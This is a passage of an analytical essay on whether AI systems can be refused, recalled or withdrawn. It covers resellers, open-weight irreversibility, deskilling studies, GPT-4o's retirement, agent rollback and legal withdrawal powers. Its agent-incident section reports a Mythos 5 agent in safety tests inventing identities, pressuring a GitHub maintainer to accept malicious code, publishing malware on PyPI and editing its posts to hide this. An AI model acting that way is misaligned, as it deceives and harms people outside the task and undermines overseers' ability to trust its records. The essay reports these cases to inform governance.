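Customers who use unofficial resellers may not get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 17 unofficial services that had been used in 187 academic papers. The team tested 24 model offerings from three of these services, and 11 failed a test that identifies a model by patterns in its answers. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A failed test does not prove that a reseller swapped the model, but the gap on the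 medical questions is hard to explain by chance. The resold models' safety also varied, and some harmfulness scores were nearly double the official ones.

A country that refuses a model could therefore end up with a worse version of it, from sellers nobody can hold responsible. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and that four of the services had already closed.

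China may be an unusually hard case, though, because it has a huge population and an AI industry that wants American models. A country whose people had voted to refuse a model would probably have fewer black-market customers. Consent also does not require a perfect geofence. A person who gets round a block mostly gets a chatbot for personal use. The country can still keep the model out of its schools, hospitals and courts, which may be most of what people had refused.

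### Robotaxis have a better fence

A robotaxi company chooses which streets its cars may use, and the software will not plan a trip beyond them. People in a city that has refused the cars cannot download one or use one through a server abroad. The cars also need depots, chargers and usually a permit, and the police can see them.

In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Later that month California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars. Cruise stopped its driverless service in the state, and no resident could have kept it running privately.

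A robotaxi's harms also stay mostly where it drives. A city without robotaxis has no robotaxi crashes, no robotaxis blocking fire engines, and no taxi drivers losing passengers to them. But the people who live inside a geofence don't necessarily decide where it goes. In August 2023, two months before the accident, a state commission allowed Cruise to expand its paid service in San Francisco over the objections of city officials.

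### What crosses the border anyway

An AI model's output can reach places where the model itself is blocked, which was the weakness of X's country blocks on Grok. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated fakes. Blocking the software in Hong Kong would not have prevented the fraud if the fraudsters were elsewhere.

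Cyberattackers choose targets by their weaknesses, regardless of the target's AI laws. Jobs can be lost through ordinary trade. A translator in a country that has refused a model still competes with foreign agencies that use it.

Imagine a country of five million people that shares a language and an open border with a much larger neighbour. After a citizens' assembly and a referendum, it refuses a powerful hosted model that all its neighbours use. The developer complies by blocking the country's internet addresses and bank cards and removing its app from the local app stores.

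| Effect of the model | Does refusing spare the country? |
|---|---|
| Use in schools, hospitals, courts and benefit offices | Almost entirely, because public bodies follow the law |
| Businesses becoming dependent on it | Mostly, at least for firms without foreign branches |
| Private use | Partly, since some people get round the block or cross the border |
| Residents' personal data reaching the developer | Partly, since foreigners can still upload residents' emails and photos |
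| Lost jobs | Partly: teachers and clerks in public offices are protected, call centres and translators much less |
| Fraudulent calls and fake videos in its language | No |
| Attacks on its hospitals and power grid | No |
| A worldwide disaster, such as an engineered pandemic | No |

The country can keep refusing with little disruption, a benefit the table understates, because its offices have not reorganised around the model. It therefore never faces the choice Panama did, between keeping a mine and losing a large part of its economy. It can also watch what happens in neighbouring countries and agree later, with much better information than they had.

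Refusing a model may leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks. If attackers abroad have a model like Mythos 5 and the country's hospitals cannot use one to find security flaws in their own systems, the refusal helps the attackers. The country could let its security staff use the model under supervision, as the United States did with selected organisations in June. This exception would be sensible, but voters would have to accept it as part of their decision.

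A country that refused the system would also miss benefits such as better tutoring and faster software, though it would still get some through trade. For example, it could buy a medicine that researchers in a neighboring country developed with the model.

Some governments try to regulate AI systems that run abroad. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output, wherever the systems run. Regulators therefore have leverage over a foreign recruitment firm that screens European job applicants, because the firm could lose its European customers. They have no such leverage over a fraudster, and a country of five million people has far less leverage over companies than a market of 450 million.

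People downstream of a dam have the same problem. Egypt gets nearly all its fresh water from the Nile, but could not stop Ethiopia from building a huge dam upstream, which opened in 2025. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires its member countries to notify and consult their neighbours before approving projects likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border, but it gives the neighbours no veto. No comparable treaty covers AI releases.

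## Can published model weights be recalled?

Published model weights can't be recalled. A developer can take down the files it published, but it can't delete the copies other people have made, and every copy is a complete working model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, calls open-weight releases irreversible. That is why O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their toolkit for correcting a release.

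### What a download contains

A downloaded model runs without any connection to its developer. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it switched its users to an older version. Had they been running the model on their own machines, each would have had to install the replacement. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that nobody can make users install a fix, and that people who want to exploit a flaw have a reason to keep the flawed version.

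A licence can forbid certain uses, and it can be terminated. Meta's Llama licences require users who break the terms to delete their copies, but to enforce this Meta would have to find those users and take them to court. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites allegations that Llama models had military uses despite an explicit ban in the licence. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the model and has no termination clause. If DeepSeek regretted the release, it would have little legal basis for asking anyone to stop using the model.

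### Counting the copies

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Within a week, its eight original models had about 540,000 downloads, and more than 550 derivatives published by other people had about 2.5 million. Derivatives are models made from the originals by further training, compression or merging. On 2 February, the Hugging Face user fdaudens counted more than 800 derivatives with over 6 million downloads, compared with 2 million for the originals. So within two weeks, about three-quarters of the downloads were of files that DeepSeek had not published and could not take down.

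Alibaba's Qwen models have many more derivatives. Constellation Research cites Hugging Face's August 2026 count of 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. The Chinese news report *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (凤凰网科技, 2026) puts the number above 170,000 by the end of November, which is consistent with that rate. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives and over 3 billion downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026).

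These figures overstate how many people use the models. Some automated systems download the same file every time they start, and almost nobody uses most derivatives. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the August data, reports that 85.6% of the public models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads.

A recall of a dangerous model would have to reach every copy, including neglected ones, because a single remaining copy could be duplicated and used again. Carmakers can recall a faulty car because governments keep a register of owners, but nobody keeps a register of people who have a model's weights.

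### What could a government still shut down?

Websites can remove a model, which makes it harder to find. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, whose creator had advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found the same person's other modified models still available. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told him that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the result to everybody is a different matter. A takedown therefore mostly stops people who would not have removed the safeguards themselves.

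Governments also have some control over the largest models, because few people have the hardware to run them. Full-size R1 needs several servers in a data centre. A government could order cloud companies to stop running such a model, and most local businesses would lose access to it. But by the same Chinese account, models with more than 100 billion weights make up only 1% of Hugging Face downloads, while models with under a billion make up 83%.

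But an order like that would not apply abroad, and it would miss the smaller versions that DeepSeek published alongside R1. Sokhansanj (2025) observes in *AI Goes Off the Grid* that models running on a personal computer work offline, where regulators cannot see them.

### Can a hosted model get loose?

A developer can recall a hosted model only while nobody else has the weights. In February 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download, and Meta never got them back. A thief who copied a hosted model's weights could also post them online.

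Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without anyone stealing the weights. A developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The new model is usually less capable than the original, but it costs far less to make. DeepSeek openly did this with its own model, R1, by training smaller Llama and Qwen models on R1's answers. If a developer publishes the weights of a distilled model, the copied abilities will remain available even if the original developer switches off its own model.

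In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies say that the companies have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Some of the requests went through the kind of resellers that get round American geofences. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to its scale and to the companies breaking the developers' terms.

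The agencies also describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy for developing AI. According to Just Security, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, made the weaker claim that theft through distillation is part of the reason for the rapid progress of Chinese models.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Better detection might hold back the next Chinese model, but it would not weaken models whose weights are already public.

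Open models now trail closed ones by two to five months on one combined ranking, according to the Chinese report on Hugging Face's figures. On a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 70%. If the US government had kept Fable 5 switched off after June, programmers everywhere could have had something about as good by the autumn. The gap is wider in science. On a test of scientific computing, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most other open models scored below 10%. For that kind of work, withdrawing a leading hosted model would still remove something people could not easily replace.

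### Can developers make the weights safer first?

A developer that plans to publish weights has to deal with misuse beforehand. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to plan for the whole range of versions others might make, including deliberately harmful ones.

OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss for extra safety tests. Its staff trained copies of the model to carry out malicious tasks, to see how dangerous other people could make it. On questions about practical biology relevant to weapons, the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open models did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models people already had, and published it in August 2025. Others have since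 made hundreds of versions without its safeguards.

That reasoning relies on "marginal risk", meaning the danger a release adds to what already exists. This test is sensible for a single release, but Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call it a moving target in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* because every new release changes the standard for the next one. Ten successive releases could each pass by adding only a little danger, and the tenth could be far more dangerous than the first. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without comparable tests.

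The most successful method so far for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers filtered out text on biological hazards. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models given safeguards after training.

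Filtering training data is suited to removing knowledge that comes from a fairly small body of specialised text. It is much less useful against hacking, because finding and fixing software flaws requires most of the knowledge an attacker needs. The developer also has to decide what to leave out before training, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do.

**Training that resists tampering.** Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. The Singapore document reports that in tests by outside researchers, the best methods for removing knowledge in this way withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has seen a batch of examples, so several hundred steps are little work compared with training a model from scratch. Attackers can also edit the weights directly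 or merge the model with another, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that current safeguards typically fail across the range of such changes. CFG adds that people can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it for their own work.

A developer could seal the weights by encrypting them so that they run only on approved chips. Before running the model, the chip would prove its identity to a server, which would send back a key that works for, say, 30 days. The chip would decrypt the weights in a protected area that the chip's owner can't read. To recall the model, whoever controls the server would stop renewing the keys, and every copy would stop working within 30 days.

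Of these methods, only sealing would make a recall possible. CFG mentions one such technique, Deep-Lock, which encrypts a model's individual weights, but considers it and similar approaches early-stage and technically demanding.

The seal would have to hold on every machine, because any owner who extracted the decrypted weights could publish an unsealed copy. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. Manufacturers can fix particular weaknesses, but the owner of a machine can keep looking for others indefinitely. People could also distil a sealed model by training another model on its answers.

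Sealing would also take away much of what people want from open weights. Researchers could not freely inspect or change the model, and users would depend on whoever issued the keys. A sealed model is more like a hosted model that runs on the customer's premises. That could suit a hospital that wants to keep patient data in the building and accepts that someone else can end the service.

### What is the ability to withdraw worth?

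Suppose a model brings society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 20% chance that it turns out to be dangerous in the second. In that case, the second period brings a net loss of 100 unless someone withdraws the model.

| Choice | Period one | Period two if safe (80%) | Period two if dangerous (20%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host the model | 10 | 10 | 0, after withdrawal | 18 |
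| Publish the weights at once | 10 | 10 | −100 | −2 |
| Wait one period, publish if safe | 0 | 10 | 0, never published | 8 |
| Host for one period, publish if safe | 10 | 10 | 0, after withdrawal | 18 |

Hosting and publishing have different payoffs only if the model is dangerous. In that case, the developer can switch off a hosted model and get 0, but cannot recall published weights and gets −100. Avoiding a 20% chance of losing 100 is worth 20, which is the difference between the expected payoffs of hosting (18) and publishing (−2). Economists call this option value, the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for the development of wild land that nobody could later restore.

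Waiting also keeps the choice open, but it gives up the gain of 10 from period one. Publishing at once gets that gain but adds a 20% chance of the loss, so it beats waiting only if the loss is under 50. If the loss is 100, publishing at once beats waiting only if the chance of danger is under 10%.

These results depend on assumptions that favour hosting or waiting:

- **Open and hosted models are equally useful.** If open weights brought more benefit, the result could change. But to beat hosting first and publishing later, they would have to bring more than 30 per period, three times as much as hosting.
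- **Withdrawal is complete.** Each 10% chance that thieves take the weights of a dangerous hosted model, and do as much harm with them, lowers the value of hosting by 2. Hosting would still beat waiting unless the chance of theft were above 50%.
- **Waiting reveals the danger.** If the danger appears only when millions of people use the model, a period in the laboratory shows nothing. Publishing afterwards would then be worth −12 on average, and never releasing the model would be better.
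- **The harm comes after the warning.** If the model helps someone make a pathogen in period one, switching it off in period two is too late.

Averaging also counts a gain of 10 as worth the same to everyone, so enough gains could make up for a catastrophe. People who would suffer the loss without sharing in the benefit have no reason to accept that. Nobody knows the real probability, so the 20% only illustrates the reasoning.

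Developers often reply that someone else will publish a similar model anyway. If there is a 60% chance of that, the expected loss that the developer's own release adds, if the model is dangerous, falls from 100 to 40. That is below 50, so publishing at once looks better than waiting. But the other company's model would probably bring most of the benefits as well. If it brought all of them, the expected gain from publishing early would fall from 10 to 4 and the expected added harm from 20 to 8, so waiting would still be better. The developers' argument works only if rivals would supply the danger without the benefits.

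### What do people gain from weights nobody can recall?

Open weights protect users from having a model withdrawn by someone else. Sokhansanj notes that a provider may raise its prices, restrict access or end the service. In June 2026, businesses that had built their work around Claude Fable 5 lost it in one evening because of a dispute they had no part in. A company running an open model on its own computers would have kept working. This protection matters even more when the threat is a government. Burkina Faso's military rulers could end the mosquito project in Bana by closing a laboratory, but they would find it much harder to take a model away from everyone who had a copy.

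Open weights also give users more control. A hospital can process patients' records without sending them to another company, and outside researchers can examine the model itself instead of only its answers. Hugging Face counted three times as many papers using only open-weight models as papers using only closed ones at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Chinese model was part of the investigation after AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

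Competition from open models also keeps prices down. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 on a web design test, and its list price was $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of communities that own their models instead of renting them. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. Another example is a Māori-language broadcaster that licenses its recordings as Te Hiku Media does. This example supports ownership more than open publication, because the communities keep control by limiting who may use the recordings.

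AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism" if only a few companies offer the best models. It argues that governments should restrict open models only on strong evidence of harm, and that other safeguards remain, such as banks that block fraudulent payments and laboratories that screen DNA orders. In August 2025 it found little evidence that open models had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. According to Mozilla, Washington considered banning open models in 2026 and decided against it.

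Stokel-Walker reports more recent evidence from September 2026, when Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, with its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, but it published the result, and others can repeat the test because the weights are public. These findings are still far from proof of a catastrophe, but with open weights, proof may come too late for anyone to act on it.

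The two sides are also talking about different people. Because published weights cannot be recalled, nobody can take away the model that the hospital and the farmers chose to use. Someone whose bank account a fraudster empties with the same model never agreed to its release and has no one to ask to withdraw it.

Hosting a model first and publishing it later, as in the last row of the table, would serve both groups better than either extreme. OpenAI came close to this in 2025, when it published gpt-oss two days before releasing the stronger GPT-5, which it kept closed. For riskier models, CFG suggests an intermediate step in which only verified researchers could download the weights, much as they apply for access to medical databases. But each extra person with a copy makes a leak more likely, as Meta found with LLaMA. During the delay, the people who most need protection from being cut off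 would have to use older models, and they may never get the newer one if hosting reveals a serious danger.

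## What remains after an AI system is withdrawn?

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects and hardest once they are clear, because by then people depend on it. The British academic David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). One of his examples was an early twentieth-century royal commission on the motor car, whose members worried most about dust from untarred roads. Britain could still have chosen almost any rules for cars then, but by the time people understood what cars did to cities, they had rebuilt cities around cars.

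A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, but the effects of its use can remain. An office may no longer employ the people who used to do the work, and the system may have sent thousands of emails.

### What stays behind in an institution?

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. It counted dual nationality as a sign of risk and disproportionately flagged families with a migration background. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some went bankrupt.

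Ending the use of the algorithm did not cancel the debts. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and that year its own reports showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Youth protection services had taken children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) treats these removals as a result of the families' financial trouble, although that is hard to establish for any one family. The algorithm was only part of the cause. Much of the damage came from people's decisions, and the inquiry blamed a harsh repayment law and the courts that upheld it.

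Frimpong calls what a withdrawn system leaves behind "AI debris". He divides it into six kinds and gives a question for detecting each.

| What remains | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Distrust | Do people the system never affected still doubt the institution? |
| Responsibility that nobody has taken | Can the institution name the person who must put things right? |
| Lost skills | Could staff do the task competently today without the system? |
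| Tainted records | Do the files still contain the system's classifications? |
| Leftover procedures | Does the workflow still assume that the system's output exists? |
| Unrepaired harm | Are particular people still living with its past decisions? |

Records that contain the system's errors are the easiest to overlook. Once somebody copies a false "high risk" label into a case file, it looks like any other entry. An official may rely on it years later, or a new system may be trained on it.

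Frimpong's other example is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. It learned from ten years of mostly male hires and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned it after failing to correct the bias reliably. Recruiters who had seen the tool's scores may have kept some of its preferences, but Frimpong says this is inference, and no independent account exists of how Amazon hired people afterwards. The Dutch evidence is much better because parliament investigated, and few companies would invite a similar investigation.

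### Do people lose the skill?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI help can weaken people's own performance. It reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the largest, 667 people solved a few easy fraction problems and then 11 more. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already primed with the solutions. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone. The other group also lost a sidebar, which had shown only solutions they had already seen, so the interruption should not explain any difference between the groups.

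The people who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, and the others solved 77%. An earlier experiment found a wider gap, 57% to 74%, but its design probably exaggerated the effect, because AI had helped some weaker participants pass the screening. In a reading test, the figures were 76% for people who had used AI and 89% for the others.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the largest experiment, those who mostly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had it. But participants chose their own approach, so this doesn't prove that asking for hints protects skills.

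The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the effect might fade by the next day or grow over years of use. Other studies with equally immediate tests found different results. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), also a randomised experiment, found no evidence of harm after the assistant was removed, and modest gains among less educated participants. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of call-centre workers who handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than before they first used it. Perhaps they had learned from its suggestions, whereas someone who only asks for the answer learns very little.

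In Poland, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before their centres introduced it. In the three months afterwards, the share in colonoscopies without AI fell to 22.4%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

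The Norwegian trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a withdrawal. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI, but their results afterwards were not significantly different from those at the start.

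This is reassuring, but thirteen doctors are too few to settle the question. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The doctors had also learned the job before they got AI. A hospital that withdrew AI after ten years would employ many doctors who had never worked without it and so had no earlier skill to recover.

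### When users don't want the withdrawal

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days by then. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

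*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something like one, and about 13% described relying on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what upset the protesters but not how many users felt the same. Lai also found that people who described the change as forced on them were more likely to speak of their rights.

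The final retirement of GPT-4o came on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had more of the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. The percentage also understates demand, because most users had no paid account and could not choose the model.

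GPT-4o stayed available to software developers, but not in the form that many of the protesters knew. Wu reports that a few days later OpenAI withdrew the version that matched the one in ChatGPT, and that the newest remaining fixed version was from November 2024.

In most disputes over dams and mines, people want a project to stop and the developer wants it to continue. With GPT-4o, the developer wanted to withdraw the model and users wanted to keep it. OpenAI had a reasonable case for withdrawal, since it had already rolled back one update of the model for flattering people, and it said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". If that reliance was harmful, the people it harmed were among those most opposed to the withdrawal.

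Wu's larger study, of 61,846 posts up to March 2026, suggests that users judged a successor by whether it preserved what they valued, and a better test score did not guarantee that. A community that votes to withdraw an AI system will probably include people who feel as the protesters did. Under a collective procedure like free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), they would lose the vote, as dissenting villagers do, but they could at least lose access gradually, as Character.AI's teenagers did.

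### Can anyone undo what an agent has done?

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company's database. Withdrawing the agent stops it from doing anything more, and engineers have two main ways to deal with what it has already done.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's files, settings and memory at a particular moment. Restoring it returns them to that state, but only on machines the engineers control. For effects elsewhere, the engineers need a compensating action, which is a new step that offsets the earlier one, such as refunding a mistaken payment.

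| What the agent did | Does a checkpoint undo it? | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a file on its own machine | Yes | None needed | Nothing |
| Changed a customer's record | Yes | Review decisions based on it | A loan the bank has already refused |
| Paid a false invoice | No | Ask for the money back | A payee who refuses |
| Sent an email | No | Send a correction | A reader who has already acted on it |
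| Published code | No | Take it down and warn users | Copies on other people's computers |

As with published weights, the sender cannot delete the copies in the last two rows or make people forget what they read in them.

Recovery can be difficult even inside the agent's own system. Suppose an agent's memory contains a false note about a customer. The agent bases a plan on the note, answers the customer and saves a new note about the conversation. Deleting the original note leaves the plan, the answer and the new note in place. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces which later steps depended on the false note, keeps those with independent support, and redoes the steps needed for a corrected answer. It produced a correct answer in 85% of 150 test cases, but in about 27%, the failure came back when the agent used the repaired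 memory again. The method cannot undo irreversible effects on the outside world, a limit that *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) also notes for agents that rewrite their own instructions.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to clean up after agents in July 2026, following hacking tests in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

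The maintainer refused the code. AISI had switched off the developer's safeguards against hacking, so the test shows what such an agent can do but provides little evidence of how often one would do it in ordinary use.

AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert on 28 July, but the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. The fake accounts and messages were still on GitHub after the runs stopped, and GitHub had to help remove them and notify the users involved. One agent had also left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used, so stopping an agent doesn't necessarily end its influence on later ones.

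Gooding (2026) reports in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* that, in another incident, Mythos 5 did publish malware on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software, and compromised a security company. PyPI can delete a package to prevent new downloads, but anyone who has already installed it must find and remove it themselves.

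### What could people prepare in advance?

Collingridge responded to his dilemma by preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct. For an AI system, much of the work that makes this possible has to happen while the system is still running well.

Staff can keep their skills by regularly doing some of the work without AI. Managers would also need to test staff without AI, because results with it can hide a loss of skill. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), the scores of people who asked for AI help overstated how well they did alone afterwards. An office can also keep its older procedure written down and rehearse it, since paper forms that nobody has used for five years are probably a poor fallback.

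The rest of the repair depends on good records. If the Dutch tax authority had marked every entry that came from its algorithm, officials could have found the affected files much faster. Each action an agent takes needs to be logged where the agent cannot edit the record. AISI could use its transcripts to reconstruct what had happened, although the agent had altered its public posts. Frimpong proposes that organisations preserve such records as soon as they withdraw a system, and name an officer responsible for the remaining harm. He admits that they would be collecting evidence against themselves. He therefore expects them to do it mainly when contracts or regulators require it, and wants protection for people who report failures in good faith, as in aviation.

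Developers can also delay irreversible actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to intervene when an agent acts: pause it, refer the decision to a person, narrow its permissions, change the action, postpone it or roll it back. Only rollback happens after the action has taken effect. Holding an email for an hour before sending it leaves time to stop it, but makes the agent slower.

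Preparation does much less for other losses. Compensation can repay a debt, but it can't return the years a Dutch child spent away from home. Notice would give GPT-4o's users time to adjust, though some would grieve anyway. People may remain distrustful whatever is done to repair the harm, and they can't undo having read a message. To avoid losses like these, someone has to be able to refuse before the system acts, as the maintainer on GitHub did.

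## Who can order a withdrawal, and who pays for it?

The GitHub maintainer could refuse the agent's code because the code needed a maintainer's approval. People affected by a released AI system rarely have that kind of control. Governments have used or prepared three powers to take such a system out of use, all held by officials.

| Power | Who can start it | Grounds | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
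| EU AI Act, article 93 | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Probably weeks or months | Developer can respond first and challenge a fine in court |
| US export control letter | Commerce Department | National security | Immediate | Narrow court review |
| California driverless permit | Department of Motor Vehicles | Unsafe cars or misleading information | Immediate | Company can ask for a hearing |

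### The European Commission's request

Under the EU's AI Act, withdrawing a system keeps it from reaching new customers, while recalling it means getting it back from existing customers or disabling it. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only the Commission can ask for either. *Article 93*, as currently published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a danger to the whole EU, but it sets no such test for a recall.

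Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that ignores a request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Commission staff may talk to the developer first. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. This can fix a problem faster than a legal battle, but the people who objected to the model have no part in the talks. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, a law firm's copy of the Act with its official commentary, likewise lists procedural rights only for developers.

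Everyone else can raise concerns. Any person may complain to a national authority, companies that build on a model may complain about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert. The Commission does not have to order a withdrawal in response to any of these.

National authorities have similar powers over high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83*, they can have a system recalled if its provider does not correct formal faults, such as a missing registration. EU lawmakers have postponed most of the high-risk rules until December 2027.

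The first test of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models may come from the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. On 6 December it was still assessing their replies, and formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

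### A letter from the Commerce Department

The American order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect as soon as Anthropic received it. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to stop chip shipments to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes, but never one this broad.

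Export licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through that review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the models' risks, but the government has not published one.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and the other concerns exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter nevertheless covered foreign nationals from every country.

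Lawyers also question whether using a hosted model is an export. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot user receives only answers and never sees the weights or the code, so the developer has released nothing. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said its export controls did not cover remote use of cloud software. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests legislators thought the department lacked this power.

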